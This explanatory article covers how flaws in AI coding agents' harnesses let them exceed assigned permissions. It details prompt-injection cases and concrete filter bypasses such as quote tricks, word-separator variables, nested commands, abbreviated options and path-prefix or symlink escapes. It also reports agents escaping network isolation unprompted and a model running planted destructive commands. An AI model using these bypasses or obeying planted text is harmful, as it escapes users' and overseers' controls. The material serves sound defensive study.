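# How coding flaws in an AI agent's integration layer let it exceed its permissions

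## What an agent's permissions are and where they are checked

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the actions it requests. The model itself only produces text, so other programs must work out which action the text describes, such as opening a file or sending a message, and perform it. All the code between the model and the systems it acts on is the agent's integration layer. Its central part is the harness, the program that runs the model in a loop and carries out its requests. Claude Code from Anthropic and Codex from OpenAI are two widely used harnesses for writing software. Many harnesses also pass requests to tool servers, which are separate programs that offer tools to agents, often through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

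The integration layer also enforces the agent's permissions. A policy sets out what the agent may do, and code in the harness checks each request against it. A bug in that code can give the agent access that nobody assigned to it, which is called privilege escalation. At worst, the agent gains root access (full control of an operating system) or administrator access (full control of an application, cluster or cloud account). *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), which draws its test material from the permission code of four agent frameworks, reports that AI systems wrote some of this code.

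### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose an agent needs to read a file called `notes.txt` in the project folder. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) outlines a loop shared by three harnesses, Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw. The harness assembles the conversation so far, calls the model and checks whether the output is a final answer or a tool request. If it is a tool request, the harness collects the tool's result and repeats the loop. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) gives pseudocode for the steps between request and result in its own harness. With the operating system included, the full sequence is as follows.

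1. The model produces a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. Here it names a file-reading tool and the path `notes.txt`. So far this is only text.
2. A parser in the harness turns the text into a data object. In Agentao the object holds an identifier, the tool's name, the decoded arguments, the matching tool and some metadata for the permission check. An invalid call goes back to the model as an error.
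3. The permission check takes the object, the policy and the current state of the session, and returns one of three answers: allow, prompt or deny. On "prompt", the harness asks a person.
4. A dispatcher passes the approved call to the code that handles that tool. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) calls this part the tool registry.
5. The handler asks the operating system to open the file. The handler runs in a process, the process runs under a user account, and the operating system checks whether that account may read the file.
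6. The harness formats the file's contents and adds them to what the model receives on its next turn.

The harness checked the request against the agent's policy, and the operating system checked it against the account's rights. The operating system would have made the same check if the developer had opened the file by hand.

The order of tests inside the harness's check also matters. Agentao first refuses actions that are always forbidden, then applies read-only mode if it is on, then the deny rules for the current run, then the rules of the host application and of the chosen mode. If no rule matches, it prompts for confirmation when the tool is flagged as requiring it, and otherwise allows the call. Jin and colleagues design the check to refuse unknown tools and malformed calls, so the remaining gap is a known tool whose author forgot the flag. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection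 of Information in Computer Systems* recommended refusing access by default, because a mistake in a mechanism that grants access tends to cause a refusal, which somebody soon notices, while a mistake in one that excludes access tends to let the request through and may go unnoticed in normal use.

### Assigned permissions and ambient authority

An agent's assigned permissions, *P*, are the set of actions the policy allows. Its ambient authority, *U*, is the set of actions that the process acting for it could take if no check stopped it. The policy forbids the actions that are in *U* but not in *P* (*U* \ *P*), but the operating system would still carry them out, so only the permission check prevents the agent from taking them.

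Consider a developer who assigns an agent one folder, `shop`, to read and edit, and starts the harness from an ordinary personal account.

| Action | Assigned to the agent? | Open to the account? | What stops the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file in `shop` | Yes | Yes | Nothing, since this is the task |
| Read the source code of another project | No | Yes | The permission check alone |
| Read saved keys for servers and cloud services | No | Yes | The permission check alone |
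| Edit the script that runs at every login | No | Yes | The permission check alone |
| Read another user's private files | No | No | The permission check and the operating system |
| Replace a system program | No | No | The permission check and the operating system |

The account can reach the other project, the keys and the login script, although the agent isn't permitted to. A bug in the check exposes them, but how much the agent gets in one step depends on the bug. A mistake in handling file paths might at first let the agent only read files. A mistake that lets one unapproved shell command run exposes all of them at once, because a shell command can do whatever the account can do. Replacing a system program requires a further flaw or an account that already had too many rights.

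Real harnesses set these boundaries in very different places. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) examines the source code of eleven of them. One, Pi, runs its built-in tools with all the permissions of the person who started it. According to its documentation, a partial sandbox inside the program would be easy to mistake for a security boundary. By default, Pi's *P* and *U* are therefore nearly the same set, so a bug would give the agent little extra access, but the keys are also unprotected. OpenCode closely resembles the table because it allows almost everything inside the project, asks before touching paths outside it, and has no operating-system isolation.

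Codex also runs the agent's actions in a sandbox, a restricted environment enforced by the operating system or a virtual machine. OpenAI's *Permissions* page lists three built-in profiles: one that allows only reading, one that also allows writing in the workspace and temporary folders, and one that removes the local restrictions. A sandbox makes *U* itself smaller, but often unevenly. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's sandbox by default confines writing to the working folder but leaves nearly the whole computer readable. With that default, the operating system would stop the agent from changing the developer's login script, but preventing it from reading the saved keys would still depend on the permission check. The University of Vermont tells its staff that the most common mistake is to assume that this sandbox restricts everything Claude Code reads.

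### Old requirements for a sound check

Least privilege is the rule of giving each component only the permissions its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that it limits the damage from an accident or error and reduces the number of programs that someone has to audit when a privilege may have been misused. For an agent, following the rule means cutting *P* down to the task and *U* down to *P*. An excessive grant breaks it, such as a cloud key with rights over a whole account when the task needs one storage folder. The code may then work exactly as written, and the harm appears when something else fails.

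*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out requirements for the permission check itself. Anderson's panel wrote it for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The threat was a legitimate user who writes programs to subvert the controls. The panel proposed a check, which security texts still call a reference monitor, that would test every access by every program against a list of what that program's user may do. The check had to meet three requirements, and a different kind of bug breaks each.

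The permission check must always run, with no way around it. Freitag describes a way around it in Claude Code, where a rule that denies reading a file blocks the dedicated reading tool and a few other built-in tools, but another tool can still read the file. The check can also fail more subtly, when it examines one action and the system performs another, for example because two programs interpret the same path differently.

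The permission check must be tamper-proof. A bug violates this requirement if it lets the agent alter the check or anything the check relies on, such as a settings file or a list of approved commands.

The permission check must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. If it is too large, it will run but give the wrong answer in more unusual cases. Anderson rejected GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, partly because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. Barbaste and colleagues found that the approval module in the Hermes harness had 3,200 lines, with 47 patterns for dangerous commands. That is small by comparison, but complete verification would also have to cover the code that prepares commands for matching against those patterns. Ordinary testing is a poor substitute for verification because, as Saltzer and Schroeder pointed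 out, normal use does not try forbidden access routes, so an unwanted one can stay open for years.

The trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for the policy to hold. For an agent, these are normally the operating system, the sandbox, the policy, the permission check, and any parser or tool component the check depends on.

A permission check can meet all of Anderson's requirements and still let a user make a program misuse its permissions. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler stored in a system directory and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in that directory, so the staff gave it permission to write there. The directory also held the company's billing file. When one customer named the billing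 file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, its licence and its user, and could not specify which one to use for a given write. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write to the file, but it should have checked whether the customer could. A confused deputy is a program tricked in this way into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. The underlying bug is that the code does not keep track of whose request it is carrying out. An agent is in the same position whenever it uses a developer's authority to act on text that a stranger wrote. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises its use. The compiler would write debugging output only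 with a token from the customer, and the customer had none for the billing file.

### What sets a flaw off

A flaw in a permission check has no effect until a tool call reaches it. The best-known trigger is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material the agent reads to change what the agent does. The text can be in a web page, a code comment or the output of a tool, and it reaches the model when the harness adds that material to the conversation. Prompt injection works because the model receives instructions and data as a single stream, with no reliable boundary between them. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls this failure "instruction boundary collapse".

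Anderson's malicious user can also trigger a flaw directly. For example, a hostile customer could type requests to a company's support agent that runs under a database account with far greater rights than the customer has.

The third trigger needs no attacker. An agent that meets an obstacle may look for another way to finish its task, and that way may depend on a bug. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, cites measured rates of up to 17.1% for harmless but unrequested actions under realistic prompting. In the far more serious incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, agents pursuing evaluation tasks got past their network isolation with no outsider directing them.

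The trigger affects how often dangerous calls arrive, but a sound check refuses the same call whatever caused it. Rashidi points out that a well-behaved model can still do damage if nothing constrains its actions, and that a successful injection achieves nothing if the execution layer refuses the action.

An agent can also cause harm without escalating its permissions. In one attack on Claude Code, instructions hidden in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and send them out in the address lookup that the network command `ping` performs. The harness asked for approval before many commands that could send data to unknown places, but its developers had exempted `ping`, so the agent misused a permission it already had. A prompt injection against Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, did cause escalation by getting the agent to edit its own settings file, after which it could run commands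 that had previously needed approval. Developers can address misuse by narrowing the policy, but to address escalation they need to repair the code that enforces it. The distinction can be unclear, since Claude Code's developers presumably never meant to let the agent send out secrets through `ping`.

In public records of such flaws, a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number identifies one disclosed vulnerability, and a CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) number identifies the type of mistake behind it. A CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) score rates its severity from 0 to 10. For instance, CVE-2025-59536 is a flaw that let older versions of Claude Code run a project's code before the user had agreed to trust the project. Rashidi gives its type as CWE-94, code injection, and its score as 8.8, which is in the "high" band.

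### Treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia, the University of California San Diego and elsewhere, argues that training models to resist planted text that could redirect them cannot be enough. Attackers have repeatedly evaded defences built into models, first in image recognition and now in language models. Natural-language instructions are also ambiguous, so a model's reading of them is a weak basis for authorisation. The paper therefore proposes placing the model outside the trusted computing base and enforcing the policy around it, as an operating system does with an untrusted program. It also treats the model as a possible attacker of the enforcing code, which must handle any call the model might produce. On this view, a bug in a harness's parser deserves as much attention as a bug in an operating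 system's kernel.

To support its argument, the paper examines eleven attacks and marks which of five principles each violated. The principles are least privilege, complete mediation, tamper resistance, secure information flow, and what the paper calls the human weak link. Complete mediation is Anderson's "always invoked" requirement, and tamper resistance applies his "tamper-proof" requirement to the whole trusted computing base. Secure information flow means that private data does not travel to untrusted places. The human weak link means that a design must account for people's mistakes.

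| Attack | What happened | Principles violated |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | A message with hidden instructions led it to collect private data and conceal it in a link | Least privilege, complete mediation, information flow |
| Devin, exposed ports | A web page led the agent to publish its file system through a testing tool | Least privilege, information flow |
| ChatGPT memory | Planted text entered long-term memory, and the app sent later conversations to an attacker | Tamper resistance, information flow |
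| Amp | The agent changed its own settings and ran unapproved code | Tamper resistance, information flow |
| DeepSeek chat | An uploaded file led to a script running in the victim's browser, which took a login token | Complete mediation, information flow |
| Terminal DiLLMa | Model output contained control codes that the user's terminal carried out | Complete mediation, information flow |
| ChatGPT Operator | A web page steered the agent into copying personal data from a logged-in site | Information flow, human weak link |
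| Devin, leaked secrets | Planted text led the agent to send out secrets with its ordinary tools | Least privilege, information flow |
| Cursor | A ticket in an issue tracker led the code editor to send out secrets | Least privilege, information flow |
| Claude Code | The agent sent out keys through `ping` | Least privilege, information flow |
| AI ClickFix | A web page led the agent to paste a command into a terminal | Least privilege, information flow, human weak link |

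In most of these cases, the attacker misused permissions the agent already had. Amp is the clearest escalation, and the DeepSeek and Terminal DiLLMa cases come close, because a browser or terminal treated a model's output as something to execute. The table shows that old principles apply to new attacks, but it is weak evidence of how often each principle fails. Ten of the eleven cases come from write-ups by one researcher, Johann Rehberger, whose site Embrace The Red is among the paper's listed affiliations. Information flow is marked in every row, so it does not distinguish the cases. The marking is also a matter of judgement. The paper's text adds least privilege to the ChatGPT memory case, and complete mediation and tamper resistance to Cursor, but the table marks none of these.

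The paper lists several limits. A policy can be enforced and still not match what its author intended, and an agent's proper permissions change with each task. People state their wishes in phrases such as "do not share sensitive data", but permission checks work on commands and file paths, and there is no reliable way yet to translate between them. Having a second model decide brings back the unpredictability that the design was meant to remove. Tracking private data through a model is also unsolved. For now, every output has to inherit the labels of every input, so labels accumulate until all the data carries every label.

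Another objection is that a capable enough agent will find a hole in whatever confines it. The paper replies that the failures so far came from incomplete implementations, and that explicit policies at least allow steady improvement, because narrowing the set of permitted actions never reopens something an earlier version excluded. The paper adds that this holds only if the code enforcing the policies works correctly.

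## Command filters that read a command differently from the shell

Coding agents do much of their work through shell commands. A shell, such as bash, reads a line of text and starts the programs it names. Harnesses usually put a filter in front of the shell that checks the text of each command. But the shell rewrites that text before running anything, so the command that runs may not be the one the filter approved.

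### How a filter reaches its decision

Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, describe a scheme of three lists that Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode all use in some form. A denylist names commands that the agent must never run, and it overrides the other lists. An allowlist names commands that may run without approval. Everything else goes to a person, or in some newer designs to a second model. Chen and Lin argue that the denylist provides most of the protection, because users approve 93% of requests, according to Anthropic. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure does not prove that users are careless.

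To apply a list, the harness must check whether a command matches an entry. The simplest way is to compare the raw text with a pattern, such as "begins with `rm`". Tokenising is more thorough: it splits the line into words as the shell would and removes quotation marks. Full parsing builds a tree of the line's structure, in which the harness can find every command, including nested ones.

The table compares three ways to enforce a policy that forbids `date`, a harmless command that prints the date and time. The first is a pattern that refuses text beginning with `date`, the second is a tokeniser that checks the first word of each command, and the third is a parser that also removes quotation marks.

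| Command as written | Pattern | Tokeniser | Parser | What bash does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `date` | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Runs `date` |
| `da''te` | Allows | Refuses | Refuses | Removes the empty quotes and runs `date` |
| `echo "$(date)"` | Allows | Allows | Refuses | Runs `date`, then prints its output |
| `d=date; $d` | Allows | Allows | Cannot tell | Replaces `$d` with its value and runs `date` |

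In the last row, the tree shows only that a variable supplies the command's name. To find the name, the filter would have to work out the variable's value as bash does, and that value can depend on files, earlier commands or the output of other programs. A conservative filter would reject the line or refer it to a person.

Parsing also helps only if the filter uses the result properly when matching patterns. *GuardFall*, a June 2026 survey of eleven open-source agents by the security company Adversa AI, found that the agent opencode parses a command into a tree but then matches patterns against the raw text of each part, so misplaced quotation marks still defeat the filter.

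### Where the filter and the shell disagree

Shell expansion is the most direct cause. Bash replaces variables with their values and splits the result into words after the filter has finished. One standard variable holds the characters that separate words, so text that the filter sees as one word can reach the program as several. In *Pwning Claude Code in 8 Different Ways* (2026), RyotaK, a security engineer at GMO Flatt Security, used that variable to get an extra option past Claude Code's filter for `rg`, a search program. RyotaK found another bypass using a bash feature that treats a variable's stored text as a prompt and runs any command inside it. Claude Code blocked the usual syntax for nested commands, but not the variable syntax that could assemble those blocked characters piece by piece.

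Nested commands can get past a filter even without variables. A line can join several commands with operators, put one command inside another's argument, or include encoded text that a second shell decodes and runs. Each part of the encoded version looks harmless, because the harmful command exists only once the parts run together. *Bad Vibes*, a Black Hat Asia 2026 talk by Ashkenazi and Tsukerman of Palo Alto Networks, showed filters that refused the Windows calculator on its own but let it run inside an argument to an allowed command. Some filters also accepted a line that redefined `ls`, which normally lists files, as a function that did something else.

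Git accepts a shortened form of a long option if no other option matches it, so `git status --verb` means `git status --verbose`. Claude Code blocked one dangerous Git option by its full name, and RyotaK got it through by leaving off the last letters. The filter also mishandled `xargs`, which runs another program on a list of inputs. The filter treated every `xargs` option as taking a value, but some take none, so it mistook the name of the program to run for an option's value.

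Some commands built into the shell change how later programs behave. `export`, for example, sets an environment variable, a named setting that programs started afterwards inherit. *Cursor Allowlist Bypass (CVE-2026-22708)*, by the researcher danusminimus, reports that the code editor Cursor ran such built-ins without confirmation even when the user's allowlist was empty. Git uses an environment variable to choose the program that displays long output. If an attacker had changed that variable, Git would start the attacker's program when the agent ran `git branch`, which normally just lists branches. A person asked to approve `git branch` would have no reason to refuse. The researcher also found variants that needed no approval.

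Many harmless-looking programs have options that can run other programs or destroy files. Claude Code allowed several supposedly read-only commands by default and used patterns to block their dangerous options. For `man`, which displays manual pages, the pattern covered the options that choose a display program but missed another option that also starts a program. The filter for `sort` had a similar gap. `sed`, a text editor driven by short scripts, was dangerous because its script language includes an instruction to run a shell command. `find` can delete the files it finds. Tokenising and parsing don't help here, because the filter parses the command correctly but its rules don't account for what one option does.

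Finally, a harness may fail to run its filter. Google's Gemini CLI had a parser for PowerShell, the newer Windows shell, but Ashkenazi and Tsukerman found that a bug made it always start the older `cmd` shell. Gemini CLI then checked only whether the text began with an allowed command, so any other command could follow. OpenHands, another open-source agent, ships a command analyser that is off by default.

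### Eleven agents, six filters

Adversa AI started with a bypass in the Hermes harness, then examined ten other popular open-source agents. For each, the researchers found the filter in the source code and wrote a test program that called its matching code directly. They tried five classes of bypass: stray quotation marks, the word-separator variable, nested commands, encoded text sent to a shell, and other programs or options with the same destructive effect. Where a bypass worked, they ran the agent on Claude Sonnet 4.6, fed it planted text, and checked whether a marker file had changed.

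Adversa AI counts ten of the eleven agents as exploitable, for quite different reasons. It leaves out Continue, whose default mode stopped destructive commands, although Continue's optional automatic mode let them through.

| Agents | Protection between agent and shell | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes, opencode, Goose | Patterns matched against raw text | Hermes failed in all five classes; opencode missed 16 of 16 cases and Goose 22 of 23 |
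| Cline with its optional filter, Roo-Code | Tokenising, then matching | Cline missed 2 of 13 cases and Roo-Code 4 of 18 |
| Aider, Plandex, Open Interpreter | No filter; a person approves commands | No protection once automatic execution was on |
| OpenHands, SWE-agent | A container, which is a form of sandbox | Held until the user chose the documented local mode, which removes the container |
| Continue | Five checks in sequence | Automatically approved none of 21 bypass cases |

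Only six of these agents had a command filter in the tested configuration, and five of the six filters failed. The other five agents had no filter, which is a separate risk. Tokenising made a large difference. Cline's filter missed 8 of 13 cases with a denylist alone, but only 2 of the same 13 with both an allowlist and a denylist.

The live attacks also required settings that not every user has. Automatic execution had to be on, or the sandbox off, and for the attacks on Cline and Roo-Code the user had to have allowed `find` or a similar command. The model also had to issue the harmful command. Sonnet 4.6 refused a plain request to delete files but issued the same command when a project's build instructions presented it as a routine step. In a test on Cline, it identified one version of the planted text as an attack and responded with a harmless search, but it carried out a more authoritative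 version. All the live tests used Sonnet 4.6 on one type of Mac, and the survey left out closed-source products such as Claude Code and Cursor.

Continue's filter works as follows.

1. It tokenises the command, which removes stray quotation marks.
2. It looks for variables, and if it finds one it asks for approval, whatever the program.
3. It extracts nested commands and judges them by the same rules. The whole line cannot get a more permissive verdict than a command inside it.
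4. It asks for approval if the line sends text to a shell or another interpreter, such as Python, without trying to judge that text.
5. It compares the command with a list of plainly destructive actions and refuses those even if the user's settings would allow them.

When a line contains something Continue's filter cannot evaluate, the filter asks a person to decide. In the default mode, Continue blocked or asked about all 24 commands in the live test. Its command-line version also has an automatic mode, which discards the "ask" verdict and runs the command. In that mode, 18 of the 24 ran or would have run, and the six on the list of refused actions stayed blocked.

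Asking for confirmation means that a developer has to approve several harmless commands per session, and such interruptions lead people to turn on automatic mode. Ordinary commands often contain variables such as `$HOME`, the user's home folder, and a command that creates a folder named after the current month contains a nested `date`. Continue's design can still let through a nested command inside a quoted argument, as well as many destructive options missing from its list of refused actions. Adversa AI acknowledges these gaps, so it overstates its results when it calls the design the only sound defence that is on by default.

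### How much a denylist leaves out

A denylist has to name every command that could achieve the forbidden result. To measure how far real lists fall short, Chen and Lin collected 1,709 denylists, containing 13,332 rules, from GitHub projects that use Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode. One list had six rules to keep the agent from printing files of environment variables, which often contain secrets. The rules covered `cat`, `grep` and four other common ways to display a file, but not `diff`, which compares two files and can print the same contents.

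Chen and Lin considered seven operations on files: reading, writing, creating, deleting, copying, changing permissions and changing ownership. A denylist *blocks* an operation if it refuses at least one command that performs it. It blocks the operation *incompletely* if some other available command performs it and the list lets that command through. For an operation *o*, the measured rate is

rate(*o*) = (number of lists that block *o* incompletely) / (number of lists that block *o*).

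Lists that ignore an operation altogether do not count, on the assumption that their authors had no wish to forbid it.

To find the missing commands, Chen and Lin built a system called ShellSieve. It gives a language model the documentation for a command and asks for arguments that would make the command perform one of the seven operations. It then runs the command in a sandbox and checks whether the operation happened. For reading, it puts a unique marker in a test file and checks whether the marker appears in the output. For deletion, it checks whether the file is gone. If an attempt fails, ShellSieve sends it back to the model with the error message, for up to five rounds of repair. ShellSieve also applies this procedure to the commands that a denylist refuses, to identify the operations the list blocks, and compares the two sets of results. The full run on a standard Debian Linux system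 took three hours and cost $25 in model use.

Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists that blocked a given file operation did so incompletely, depending on the operation. Rashidi attributes this range to different classes of bypass, but Chen and Lin calculated the rates by file operation. Popular projects did somewhat better on four of the seven operations, but the rate of incomplete blocking stayed above 44.4% at every level of popularity. Only 11 lists, however, came from projects with at least 1,000 GitHub stars.

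Because ShellSieve runs every proposed command, the bypasses it finds are real, and a more thorough search could only find more. The developers' intentions are uncertain, since Chen and Lin infer them from the commands that a list refuses. Someone who forbids Python for fear of arbitrary programs may therefore be counted as trying to forbid every file operation that Python can perform. The threat model also assumes an attacker who knows the list and controls which commands the agent proposes. A developer who put `rm` on a denylist to prevent accidents may have got what they wanted, even though `find` can also delete files.

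The study tested three explanations for the gaps. The first was that people who write the lists may not know the missing commands exist. For every operation except deletion, less widely installed commands were more likely to bypass the lists, which fits this explanation. The second was that list writers may leave out versatile commands because they need them for other work. Commands that performed more than one of the seven operations bypassed a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for commands that performed only one. The results did not support the third explanation, that it is hard to tell what the missing commands can do. Bypasses were more common among commands whose short public help page mentioned the operation (40.1%) than among the rest (5.7%).

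To be complete, a list that blocks reading would need 217 more entries on average, and one that blocks writing would need 97. The 217 may include several forms of the same command, since the comparison of versatile and single-purpose commands covers only 144 commands. These figures are also specific to one Debian installation, and each newly installed program can increase them.

Anthropic's Claude Code has a built-in list of interpreters, shells and similar programs that its automatic mode sends to a second model for review, even if the user has allowed them. Chen and Lin found that the list omitted a text-processing language, standard on Unix systems, that can start a shell. They reported the omission to Anthropic, which was still reviewing it when they published.

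### Patches and the bypasses that followed

Vendors have repaired many of these filters, but researchers have repeatedly found new ways past them. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman reported 26 command injections, meaning ways to make a product run a command its filter should have stopped, in 16 coding products. Claude Code and Amazon's Kiro had four each, Cursor three, Gemini CLI and Roo Code two each, and the other eleven products one each. The slides do not give the number of products or filters that withstood testing, so a failure rate cannot be calculated. Only seven of the 26 injections received CVE numbers, and five of those were reserved but not yet public at the time of the talk, so CVE counts are a poor way to compare products. The researchers found that most big vendors fixed bugs quickly but were slow to assign CVE numbers, and that some vendors did not consider commands triggered by prompt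 injection a severe problem.

Claude Code has the longest public series of these flaws. Some records appeared months after the fix, so version numbers are a better guide to the order. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025) attributes a flaw fixed in version 1.0.4 to an overly broad allowlist of safe commands. The agent could read a file and send its contents over the network without approval, much as in the `ping` attack. GitLab's *CVE-2025-54795* (2025) describes a parsing error that let an untrusted command bypass the approval prompt through `echo`, which normally just prints text.

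Version 1.0.93 fixed all eight of RyotaK's bypasses, which share the number CVE-2025-66032. MITRE's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), the official record, attributes them to errors in parsing the word-separator variable and short options. RyotaK's broader account also includes options that the filter's developers had overlooked. In response, Anthropic replaced the filter's list of dangerous arguments to refuse with a list of arguments to allow.

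Other parsing errors emerged in the following months. *GHSA-qxfv-fcpc-w36x* (2025), a September entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, describes an approval bypass through `rg`. OSV's *GHSA-7mv8-j34q-vp7q* (2025), from November, describes a way to write to any file through `sed`. Both scored 8.7 for severity. Version 2.0.55 then corrected the validation of piped `sed` commands, according to Snyk's *Command Injection Affecting @anthropic-ai/claude-code package, versions &lt;2.0.55* (2026). Snyk's companion notice for versions before 2.0.57 concerns `cd`, which changes the current folder and so changes which files later commands affect. GitLab's *CVE-2026-24887* (2026) describes another bypass, through `find`.

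Until version 2.0.74, Claude Code misread syntax that is specific to zsh for overwriting a file. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-24053* (2026), this flaw let the agent write outside its working folder without asking, if the user ran zsh and an attacker could get text into the conversation. In an assessment attached to the record, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed no known exploitation but rated the technical impact as total.

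After Google fixed the bug that made Gemini CLI select the wrong Windows shell, the PowerShell parser correctly found both commands in a chained line. But PowerShell is also a programming language, and its parser does not classify a call to a built-in method as a command. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman could therefore start a program through a method call placed beside an allowed command, and the filter would find only the allowed command. On bash, Gemini CLI's parser also caught chained commands but missed redirection, which connects a command's input or output to a file. Bash can also use redirection to open a network connection, and Mint Security's *Agent sandboxes can break* describes how an allowed `mkdir`, which creates folders, could open one without approval. Mint Security reported the flaw in December 2025, and Google fixed it in January 2026.

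Cursor took longer to fix its flaw in handling built-in commands. Danusminimus reported it in August 2025, and in September Cursor called it a systemic issue and said two major initiatives were under way. Cursor released the fix in January 2026. In its guidance, Cursor describes the allowlist as "best-effort", warns that bypasses are possible and tells users never to choose the "Run Everything" mode.

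Later in 2026, contestants exploited Cursor in two entries at the Pwn2Own Berlin hacking contest, according to Rashidi. Rashidi does not give the causes, so these may not have been filter flaws. Another entry exploited Codex's failure to neutralise control sequences in its input and won $40,000. The contest excluded attacks that only manipulated the model and attacks that needed an unsafe or permission-free mode, so the successful entries had to cross a security boundary during ordinary use.

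### Whether allowlists solved the problem

Omissions are less dangerous in an allowlist than in a denylist, because a command missing from an allowlist only triggers a request for approval, while one missing from a denylist runs. Developers using an allowlist therefore don't need to anticipate every dangerous option of `man` or `sort`. Saltzer and Schroeder argue for refusing by default for this reason, and RyotaK recommends the change that Anthropic made for the same reason.

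An allowlist still depends on the filter identifying the command correctly. The flaws that Anthropic fixed in versions 2.0.55, 2.0.57 and 2.0.74 came after it switched to an allowlist, and they involved misread pipes, folder changes and zsh syntax. Gemini CLI's filter also used an allowlist and applied its rule correctly, but only to the one command it had found. In Cursor, built-in commands ran without being on the allowlist, so even an empty allowlist didn't block them.

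An allowlist entry can also permit much more than its name suggests. Formal's *Allowlisting some Bash commands is often the same as allowlisting all* gives the example of `go test`, which runs the tests in a project written in the Go language. Because a test can start any other program, an agent that may edit files and run `go test` without approval can run a forbidden command by putting it in a test. Adversa AI used the same weakness in a live attack on Plandex. The agent ran `make test`, a routine command, but an attacker had changed the project's Makefile, which defines what `make` does, so that the command deleted the user's cloud credentials. Plandex had no filter, but a filter that examined only the command would not have detected the attack.

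Lists of approved web addresses can be too broad in the same way. Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages had advance approval for all of `huggingface.co`, a site where anyone can publish AI models. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), planted text could direct the agent to fetch files from an attacker's pages there without an approval prompt, even when the user had restricted the agent's tools. The site counts such requests as downloads, and the attacker could use the counts to receive information from the agent. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* describes this as a later discovery by Novee Security, which had already shown that instructions hidden in a GitHub issue could make Claude Code run an attacker's code on a build server. Approving only particular pages would have been more precise, but would have led to more approval requests.

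A harness can avoid some of these problems by starting a program directly with a list of arguments, without a shell. Variables and nested commands then remain plain text, but `go test` and `make` still run whatever commands or code the project's files contain.

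## File checks that miss the file actually opened

Harnesses and tool servers also control which files an agent may open, usually by comparing the path in a tool call with the path of a permitted folder. But the operating system works out which file a path refers to when a program opens it. If that file differs from the one checked, the agent can read or change a file outside the folder.

### Folder limits and canonical paths

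Claude Code normally limits file operations to its working folder and subfolders. For any other path, it asks the user or refuses, according to the security company Cymulate. Anthropic's Filesystem MCP server, which lets agents read, write and list files, takes a list of permitted folders from the user at start-up. The operating system usually lets both programs access far more than those folders.

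One file can have many paths. `.` stands for the current folder and `..` for the folder above, so `/work/shop/../notes.txt` leads to `/work/notes.txt`. A symbolic link is a file system entry that points to another file or folder, and a program that opens the link normally gets the target. A canonical path is the full path from the top of the file system, with every `.` and `..` resolved and every link replaced by its target. A sound check converts both the permitted folder and the requested path to canonical form, then tests whether the path lies inside the folder.

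### Comparing paths as text

Suppose a policy assigns an agent the folder `/work/shop`, and the company keeps salary records in `/work/shop-payroll`. A simple check might test whether the requested path begins with the text `/work/shop`.

| Requested path | Begins with `/work/shop`? | Inside the folder? |
|---|---|---|
| `/work/shop/prices.csv` | Yes | Yes |
| `/work/shop-payroll/salaries.csv` | Yes | No |
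| `/work/shop/../notes.txt` | Yes | No |
| `/work/notes.txt` | No | No |

Resolving the `..` before the comparison corrects the third row but not the second, because the first ten characters of the payroll path still match. A correct check compares whole folder names, so it treats `shop-payroll` and `shop` as different folders.

Beber's *EscapeRoute* describes this error in the Filesystem server, identified as CVE-2025-53110. The server normalized the requested path, then checked only whether it began with the permitted folder's path. An agent could therefore list, read and write files in any neighbouring folder whose name started with the permitted folder's name. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 7.3. Beber reported it on 30 March 2025, and Anthropic released the fix, version 2025.7.1, on 1 July.

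Because Anthropic had also written Claude Code, Beber looked for the same mistake there and found it. Claude Code's check converted both paths to absolute form, then compared their beginnings as text. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-54794*, an attacker exploiting this flaw needed a way to get text into the agent's conversation and a folder with a matching name, or a way to create one. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 0.2.111. CIRCL's *ghsa-pmw4-pwvc-3hx2* (2025), a copy of the advisory, adds that automatic updates delivered the fix and that Anthropic later forced users off all versions before 1.0.24.

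The error exposes only folders whose names start with the allowed folder's name, but such names are common. A developer with a folder called `shop` may well have a `shop-backup` or `shop-old` beside it.

### Following symbolic links

The path `/work/shop/report.txt` doesn't show whether `report.txt` is a link, so the check has to query the operating system. The Filesystem server did this but mishandled the result, which led to the flaw CVE-2025-53109.

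1. The server obtained the canonical path of the requested file.
2. If that path lay outside the permitted folders, the code raised an error in order to refuse the request.
3. An error handler caught the refusal. Its author had meant it for new files, which have no canonical path yet, so it checked the folder that would contain the file.
4. The folder containing the link was a permitted one, so the handler approved the original path.

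The server found the forbidden target and then opened it anyway, so an agent could read or write any file the server's account could reach. In Beber's demonstration, the attacker already had access to the machine as a local user with few rights. The attacker created the link, and Claude ran on behalf of a user with more rights. OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) also gives this flaw a score of 7.3, and the July release fixed it.

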